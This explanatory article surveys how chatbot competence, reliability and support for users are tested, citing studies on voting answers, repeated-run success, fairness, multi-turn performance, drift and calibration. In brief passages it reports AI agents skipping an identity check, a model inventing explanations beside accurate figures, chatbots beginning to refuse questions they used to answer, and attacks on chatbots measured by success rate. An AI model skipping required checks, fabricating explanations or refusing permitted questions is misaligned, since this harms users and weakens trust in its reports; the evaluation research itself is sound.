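These figures don't show how often a chatbot misleads its users. The designers chose questions that only an expert could answer and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Most users ask easier questions, and many chatbots can look up the answer. Hallucination rates can also vary with a chatbot's settings. Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium. The pharmacy chain would have to test the version its customers will use, on its customers' questions.

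### A test on voters' questions

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested chatbots on questions about how to vote. The correct answers are hard to compile because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places depend on the state, county or precinct and change with each election. An answer that is right for Ohio in the spring may be wrong for Georgia, or wrong for Ohio by the autumn. Evaluators therefore need reference answers that specify a place and a date.

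The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots by asking them about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. This objection is serious in principle, because a company may add instructions, search or warnings to its public product, and a test that bypasses them examines a different system. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface, which suggests that the missing safeguards don't explain most of Claude's errors. Microsoft said it had improved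 Copilot's election answers. If so, the one-in-four figure was out of date for voters who asked later, and evaluators should repeat such a test for as long as people depend on the answers.

Other tests produced very different rates. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), sorted failures by type. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news, including elections.

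| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, generic questions in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| ISD, generic questions in English | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

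The tests used different questions and chatbots, so the table can't be used to rank them. But two studies appear twice, with the same answers judged by different standards, and the change in standard more than doubles the failure rate in both. Headlines could therefore report the same replies to election questions as a 90% failure rate or a 36% error rate.

ISD's categories also help a reader judge how much harm an answer could do. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Someone who believed that would have missed the vote. Most of the incomplete answers were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or another way to prove one's identity. Those omissions could also keep someone from voting, though many voters would not have been affected. An answer that sends the voter to the county election office may be the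 best a chatbot can give when it can't confirm the local rule, so an evaluator should count it separately from both errors and correct answers.

### What people achieve with a chatbot

All these tests measure the quality of the chatbot's replies, but a good reply doesn't guarantee the outcome the user wants, such as a vote that counts or the right treatment. The best-known evidence comes from Bean and colleagues' medical study, in which people using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

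In this randomised trial, the researchers assigned each participant by chance to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group without a model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in the results are probably due to the help people received. The scenarios came from a set of ten. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

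| Task | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model also did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. Models working alone outscored people using them by about 60 percentage points at naming a condition but only about 12 at choosing care, so an evaluator can't predict users' performance by subtracting a standard amount for human error from a model's test score. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing participants with a language model that played the patient, but the results did not predict how real people would do.

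The gap could be much smaller with newer models. It could also be wider, if the models now score higher when tested on their own but people still leave out the same facts. Evaluators therefore shouldn't apply the old percentages to a chatbot released in late 2026.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that using AI improved people's knowledge of political issues about as much as searching the internet did. Less information was lost in conversation, perhaps because someone who asks about a party's policy doesn't have to describe a pain or decide which of their symptoms matter.

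Trials like these are slower and more expensive than marking replies. Srivastava and colleagues note that very few businesses run them for chatbots, except in health, where the trials have been small. The pharmacy chain could start with a few hundred customers and some invented prescriptions. Half the customers would use the chatbot, and the other half would use whatever they normally do. The chain would then record what the chatbot said and what each customer decided to take.

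## How is a chatbot's reliability tested?

ChatGPT and the rule-based chatbot in the state-capitals test would both get full marks for competence. The student could tell them apart only by keeping the question the same and changing the user's name, which should not have mattered.

In most reliability tests, the evaluator varies one thing, holds the rest fixed, and measures how far performance drops or how much the replies differ.

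| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only chance | The prompt, settings and version | How often the chatbot succeeds every time |
| Paraphrases | The wording | The meaning | Loss of accuracy |
| User identity | The user's name, age, sex or group | The request | Differences in quality or content |
| Long conversations | How many messages the facts are spread over | The facts | Loss of accuracy, and the gap between good and bad runs |
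| Unfamiliar situations | The subject, tools or data format | The standard of success | Loss of accuracy, and the worst result |
| Hostile input | Attempts to make the chatbot break a rule | The rule | The share of attempts that work |
| Private data | Who asks, and how | The data and who may see them | Leaks |

### Chance and context

Srivastava and colleagues model a conversation as a dynamical system, meaning one whose next state depends on its earlier states. If u(t) is the user's message at turn t and s(t) is the chatbot's, the chatbot's next message is

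s(t+1) = F(u(t), …, u(t−m), s(t), …, s(t−m)) + G(e(t))

In this equation, m is the number of previous turns the chatbot remembers, F is the part of its behaviour that is the same every time, and G(e(t)) is noise. Chance affects the choice of each word, so the plus sign isn't literal. But the equation still separates changes in a reply caused by differences earlier in the conversation from changes caused by chance.

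A chatbot has exact stability if it gives the same reply every time it receives the same prompt. It has bounded stability if its replies are merely similar, as judged by people or by a numerical comparison of meaning. Srivastava and colleagues classified ChatGPT's replies about the capital of Alabama as having bounded stability.

A few replies can't establish either kind of stability. If ChatGPT offers to discuss civil rights with one user but not with another who has a different name, the name may be the cause, or the same user might have got a different reply a minute later. Srivastava and colleagues therefore want evaluators to repeat such experiments several times. If the offer appeared in six of ten replies under one name and none of ten under the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but three of ten under both would give no sign that the name mattered.

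### Succeeding every time

A stable reply can still be wrong, so evaluators also count repeated successes. The usual measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, which are chatbots that can take actions such as issuing a refund. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

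That calculation assumes the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. If an agent instead always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Evaluators have to run each task several times to distinguish these two agents, because their averages are the same.

If an agent succeeds on c of n recorded tries, Yao and colleagues estimate its chance of k successes by

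C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. Nine successes in ten tries give 9/45, or 20%, for eight in a row. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43% again, but that shortcut is too generous on average when the tries are few, because it exaggerates the effect of lucky runs.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight tries (pass^8) was about 25%. Much newer models show similar gaps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting, with 20 tries at each task. A language model played the customer or employee, and a program checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

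| Model | Average success | Tasks completed on all 20 tries | Tasks completed on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46% | 29% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it completed on every try, and many more that it failed on every try. A company using Astra could find the tasks it always fails and give them to staff. Kimi-K3 completed nearly every task at least once, which helps only if someone can tell which try worked. That is often difficult, because across 12 models, two-thirds of failed tries ended normally after the agent had changed a record, with no error in the last response from its tools.

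Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score this kind of sameness separately from success. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This consistency score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks and found low consistency throughout. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the true consistency of the more erratic models is probably even lower.

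Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. They found that accuracy rose much faster than their combined reliability score over 24 months of model releases.

### The same question in other words

A chatbot should give a man on warfarin the same advice whether he asks "can I take ibuprofen?" or "is ibuprofen all right for me?" To test for this consistency, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each task in five ways. They divided accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Many models lost accuracy on the reworded tasks, some much more than others, and the latest models did only modestly better than earlier ones.

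This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the chatbot gets a perfect score. Evaluators should also count how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The wording of a question can matter more when a chatbot looks up documents before it replies. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, rewrote 750 questions as lists of clues and tested them with seven search methods. The average score fell by 11.7 points out of 100 with a method that matches words, but by only 1.4 to 2.8 points with three methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords. A company that changes its chatbot's search method should therefore repeat the paraphrase test, even if the language model is the same.

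### Who is asking

The state-capitals test is a small test of counterfactual fairness, one of four families of fairness definitions in the survey *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023). By this definition, a chatbot treats a user fairly if it would have given the same reply had the user belonged to another group. Group fairness compares how a chatbot treats whole groups. For example, a chatbot should refuse to write jokes based on racial stereotypes whichever group the jokes are about.

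OpenAI's researchers ran a much larger name test for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They took the first messages of real chats, changed the user's stored name, and generated new replies with six of the company's models. Another language model compared the replies for differences in quality and for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because John might get the nursing advice on another run, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

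The researchers found no significant difference in quality between genders or races, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, averaged across very different tasks. When users asked for a story, however, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

These results are reassuring about names, but OpenAI was testing its own products on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. The automatic judge's assessments also matched human ones less closely for race than for gender. Swapping the name on the same message doesn't test the effects of differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

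Studies of real users can capture those differences, but their results are harder to interpret. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because some of their groups were small. The women may also have expressed different beliefs from the men, which a test that changed only the user's name would have ruled out.

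### When an answer should change

Some differences between replies are good. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of whether models give the same facts to users of different backgrounds, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared border documents to a library card when explaining them to children, but not to adults. A measure that counts every difference as a fault would penalise the model for this sensible explanation.

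In the same study, one model answered a question about border security by telling some users about enforcement and others about geography. The first group averaged 39 years old, and the second averaged 21 and was 64% female. This difference is harder to defend than the previous result, because younger users need simpler words more often than they need different facts.

Eloundou and colleagues give reasons for and against ignoring a user's name. A chatbot can't reliably infer someone's group from a name, but if tailoring replies to likely preferences helps users on average, ignoring the name loses that benefit. The boundary between helpful tailoring and harmful stereotyping is also unclear. The researchers' method sometimes flagged a recommendation of an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name as a harmful stereotype, but such a user may either like the suggestion or be tired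 of getting it.

When evaluators change a detail in a prompt, they can start by asking whether the change affects the right answer. If a man taking warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for him, his name is irrelevant, but his age and the warfarin matter because older age and warfarin both raise the risk of bleeding. A good test includes pairs of prompts that should get the same answer and pairs that should get different ones. A chatbot that approves ibuprofen for everyone would pass the first kind but fail the second when the evaluator adds warfarin to the prompt.

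How consistent a chatbot should be also depends on its purpose. Rabanser and colleagues note that people want the same output each time from an agent that writes code in an automated process, but not from a brainstorming tool. Someone who asks twice for café names probably wants new ones the second time.

### When the facts arrive in pieces

People often leave out facts at first and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests how this affects chatbots. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs when some keep melting. A language model playing the user first asked how long he would need, then supplied one fact per message. The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models and simulated more than 200,000 conversations in all.

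The study scored each instruction by the average result, aptitude (the 90th percentile of the ten results), and unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles). When the instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once, average performance fell by 39% and aptitude by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%. In a good run the models could usually still do the task, but their bad runs became much worse. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

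Even with the randomness in word choice at its lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad runs. This may be because, as in the dynamical model, each reply becomes part of the input to the next, so a small early difference can grow.

These models are now old, but newer ones have the problem too. Handa and Azad ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them with a search method attached. With search, average performance fell by 11.7%, and unreliability rose by 47%. Their tasks were different, so the smaller loss doesn't show that models have improved. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100 on average, though its unreliability nearly doubled. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also found that the models that did best with complete instructions did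 not always lose the least in conversation.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and Hayashi blame the models for guessing too early and then relying on their guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, consider an early guess a reasonable way to help someone who has asked an incomplete question. They attribute the failure to a misunderstanding in which the simulated user never corrects a wrong guess and the model takes the next message as approval. They argue that larger or better-trained models alone cannot fix this, because the information about what the user meant is missing.

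But in these tests the model has all the facts by the last message, and it does well when given the same facts in a list. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that on mathematics problems, deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation restored part of the lost performance, which supports Laban and Hayashi's explanation. Liu and colleagues make a stronger point about the simulated users. Real people might object to a wrong guess, in which case the tests overstate the loss. Laban and Hayashi expect the tests to understate it, because real users also wander off the subject and may never supply every fact.

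*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions that real patients had asked. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and every other model's score fell too. Some of the decline may have occurred because follow-up questions are harder, so it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation on performance.

A chatbot can also give a correct answer and then get it wrong later. In Srivastava and colleagues' model, the set of correct replies should be "forward-invariant", meaning that once the chatbot gives a correct reply, its later replies stay correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of programming requests and found that in between 40% and 73% of tasks, something that had worked earlier stopped working.

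The pharmacy chain could test its chatbot by having a customer ask what to take for back pain and mention warfarin only in the third message. If the chatbot has already suggested ibuprofen, the evaluator would score whether it clearly withdraws the advice.

### Unfamiliar situations

A chatbot may also meet conditions that its developers didn't try. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and separately changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy, and did better than they had with simple rewordings.

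Li and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because about 80% of failures in their test involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Their sorting method inflates that share, because it put a failure in this category even when the failure also fitted others. The difficulties also differed from a timeout, which an agent can often get past by trying again. One agent in the test tried to upgrade an employee's access, and the system refused because the employee already had some. Trying again would not have helped, because company policy required the agent to treat the upgrade as a new request. Evaluators who only simulate broken connections will miss failures like this.

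Results can vary just as much from one subject to another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks but only 8% of car-insurance tasks. Ranking models by their worst subject instead of their average changes the order. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average but completed 50% of travel bookings, while GPT-5.6-sol, third on average, completed at least 57.5% of tasks in every subject. The margins of error are wide, so the new order is uncertain, but the success rate on bookings matters more than the average to a business that handles them.

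### Attackers and private data

In a test with hostile input, the evaluator tries to make the chatbot break a rule that it normally follows. The hostile input may come from the user or from text in a web page or document that the chatbot reads. The evaluator keeps the rule the same across attempts and counts how many succeed. The test also needs harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would resist every attack.

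Averages are even less informative here than for ordinary users, because an attacker can choose the method that works best and keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, so an unchanged chatbot that passed last year may fail this year.

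Privacy tests check whether a chatbot leaks private information, whether or not someone is trying to extract it. An evaluator could put an invented medical history in one customer's account and try to retrieve it through another. The chatbot's behaviour matters as well as the result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller offers a booking number. The caller may be genuine, but anyone who guessed a booking number could get in the same way.

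For rules like this one, Rabanser and colleagues have a language model look for violations and rate the harm of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average harm of a violation)

An agent that causes minor harm in 16% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.96, and so does one that causes severe harm in 4%. The second could be much worse for a pharmacy if a severe violation means publishing a customer's prescriptions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. Evaluators should also report severe violations separately from minor ones.

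### Updates that nobody announces

All of these tests measure the version the evaluator tried. Many businesses build their chatbots on a model that another company runs, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider can change the model, its safety rules or the surrounding software while the name and address stay the same. A chatbot might then start refusing questions it used to answer. Srivastava and colleagues list reproducibility among the open problems of chatbot testing, since developers need to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. The researchers propose recording test sessions. A recording preserves what happened, but repeating the session may not reproduce the fault if the model has changed.

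Unannounced changes also weaken published evaluations. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use.

Evaluators can watch for changes by keeping a fixed set of requests and running it regularly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the drift between version t and the next as

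D = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. D is the share of requests that get a different outcome. A change may be an improvement, so a high D only identifies requests that someone should inspect. A low D can also hide trouble: if the chatbot used to warn the man about ibuprofen and now approves it, both outcomes count as answering. The evaluator has to check correctness separately.

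Answers can also differ between versions by chance. If two runs of the same version differ on 6% of requests, a 7% difference between versions is weak evidence that anything has changed. Evaluators should measure how much runs of the same version differ before they interpret a difference between versions.

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some providers report for each piece of text a model produces. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single piece and compare its average probability over time. They detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The pharmacy chain could run this check every hour and repeat its full set of drug questions whenever the probabilities changed. If the answers had become worse, the chain might be unable to restore the old version,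 so it would need another chatbot or a pharmacist ready to take over.

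## How is support for human interaction tested?

Support for human interaction concerns whether users can understand and use a chatbot's replies, which correct answers alone don't guarantee. For example, a chatbot might tell a man on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen that "NSAIDs potentiate anticoagulant-associated haemorrhage". The answer is correct, but he may not know that ibuprofen is an NSAID or that warfarin is an anticoagulant. He also needs to see how sure the chatbot is, check where the answer came from, and know what the chatbot can't do, such as look up his prescriptions. Finally, he needs to remember that he is talking to a machine.

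Evaluators can test parts of a chatbot's support for human interaction without users. A program can check whether its links work, and test questions can show whether the percentage confidence it states matches how often it is right. But users benefit only if they open the links or take the percentages into account. Srivastava and colleagues point out that research on explaining AI has mostly assumed a reader who understands the model's choices, as a developer would. Most chatbot users are not developers, so evaluators have to watch ordinary people use the chatbot.

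### Isolating one feature

The pharmacy chain could test whether links to sources make its customers safer by running a randomised trial, which web businesses call an A/B test. It would assign people by chance to a chatbot with links or to the same chatbot without them. Comparing customers who open links with those who don't would be less reliable, because the people who open them may be more careful to begin with.

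Bean and colleagues' medical trial tested whether having a chatbot helped. In a trial of one feature, every participant has the chatbot and only that feature varies.

Such a trial needs to include enough wrong answers for participants to encounter them. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a participant who asks eight questions has a 66% chance of seeing no errors, so researchers would learn little about whether links help people catch errors. Researchers often prepare the answers in advance and make half of them wrong. Everyone then sees the same text, though participants can't ask follow-up questions as they would at home. Because the chain could not deliberately give real customers wrong advice about drugs, it would have to use invented cases and tell participants afterwards which answers were false.

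A short trial also can't show lasting effects. People might open every link in the first week and none by the third month.

### Calibration of stated confidence

A chatbot's stated confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it says it is 90% sure of are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

Suppose the chain's chatbot answers 200 questions. It says it is 90% sure of 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% sure of the other 100, of which 60 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points at the 90% level and correct about itself at the 60% level. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

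ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and conf_b and acc_b are the average confidence and the accuracy in that group. The result is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

If 80 of the "60% sure" answers had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%. Comparing them would show no problem, although the chatbot was off by 20 points at each level. The ECE would be 0.20, which describes the chatbot's calibration better. But if an evaluator put all 200 answers in one group, the ECE would be zero.

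Because the ECE depends on the grouping, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²

A lower score is better. The "90% sure" answers in the example score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², which is 0.25. If the chatbot had said 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for a single fixed number. By this measure, claiming 90% was no better than saying 50% every time, which would also have scored 0.25.

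A chatbot that said "70% sure" every time and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence wouldn't help users find the wrong answers. Evaluators therefore also calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

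A model can do badly on calibration and fairly well on AUROC. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then estimated its chance of solving each one. Its estimates for the 87 problems that proved suitable implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its AUROC was still 0.71, as it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide what to try first, but not as actual probabilities of success.

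The test was a difficult one for the model's calibration because choosing problems with high estimates tends to select overestimates. The AUROC is also imprecise because there were only nine solutions, several of them closely related.

### How well calibrated are the models?

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the results depend heavily on how hard the questions are. In one set, a model had to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables.

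| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models lowered their confidence when the task became harder, but not by enough. An evaluator could therefore find the same model overconfident by choosing harder questions or underconfident by choosing easier ones. The pharmacy chain should measure calibration separately for common and obscure drug pairs.

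Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. All 11 models are now old, but newer ones still differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and stated 97.9% confidence on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated only 89.3% confidence. The quiz had just 34 underlying questions, most of them easy for these models, so the results are weak evidence about harder work.

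ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered only 70.5% correctly, against Gemini's 82.7%, but nearly matched the best models with a score of 0.105, evidently because the volunteer had a better idea of which answers were doubtful.

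Evaluators also need a rule for replies that don't give a number. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead counted refusals as random guesses at 25% confidence, because dropping them would inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions.

It is also unclear what the numbers measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that the numbers may partly reflect how the evaluator words the request. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), they reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

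Chatbots usually express doubt in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and had people annotate them. An evaluator can similarly ask readers what percentage "probably" or "I think" suggests to them, and calculate calibration as before. If readers take "probably safe" to mean 90% and such answers are right 70% of the time, the chatbot is misleading them even though it never stated a number.

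### Whether users benefit from seeing the doubt

Good calibration gives users accurate information about the chatbot's doubts, but they may not use it well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before deciding. The researchers assigned each person to one of four displays:

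- no information about uncertainty
- one bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram giving a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain of the word

None of the displays reliably improved participants' accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram barely changed how often people agreed with it, but made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere, perhaps because inspecting the model's arguments felt like checking.

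The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also used its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own visual design. The researchers defend this as true to how real systems work. They also didn't select answers with accurate uncertainty estimates, so some participants may have seen low uncertainty beside a wrong answer, a case where no display can help much. An evaluator should measure calibration before testing how to display uncertainty.

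The wording of uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

### Showing several answers

A chatbot could also reveal its uncertainty by showing how much its answers vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university three displays, in varying order: one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Participants filled in questionnaires about trust, mental effort and how human the system seemed.

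The researchers found no significant effect on any questionnaire. This is weak evidence that the display makes no difference, because the study had 19 participants divided among four questions and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The interviews are more informative. One participant said of the usual display, "If it's a single one, I'm more inclined to trust it", and took the conflicting answers to mean the model had no idea. Another thought varied answers showed how much the model knew. A third said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google.

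Trusting the most common answer is dangerous because a model can repeat the same mistake. One of the study's questions was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so it can't be her, and the answer is Clarissa. Of ten GPT-4 answers that the researchers reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong. A modern model would have no trouble with this puzzle, but the majority answer could still mislead users on any question that a model usually gets wrong.

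### Explanations and sources

Most chatbots explain their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people who see the reasoning notice when it is bad. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

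The first two columns of figures in the table are the experiment's results. The last two are calculated from those results and show the share of questions participants would get right if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and participants kept agreeing with it at the same rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | User accuracy, Theta 50% right | User accuracy, Theta 90% right |
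|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. The more important comparison is between rows, where explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated Theta's justification on a seven-point scale, and answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong. Asking users only whether they found the explanations convincing would therefore not have shown whether explanations helped them spot errors.

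Sources did better than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Unlike an explanation, a source gives the reader something to check that the chatbot didn't write. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, roughly the same level as when users saw neither.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. Most of the people who opened one still gave the wrong answer. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. Evaluators should check whether each source supports the claim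 beside it before they credit a chatbot for citing sources.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil said that the country had about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is just under half and contradicts the answer. But the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in explanations for three of the 12 questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether one would also make people less likely to agree with a right answer.

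Contradictions don't reliably reveal false answers, since a false explanation of why ibuprofen is safe with warfarin could be consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots should highlight inconsistencies when they do occur. Sánchez proposes a stricter use of sources, in which a "receipt" traces each claim to its evidence. Sánchez describes an incident in which a model combined accurate tables of figures with invented explanations. A reader who confirmed the figures might well have believed the explanations too.

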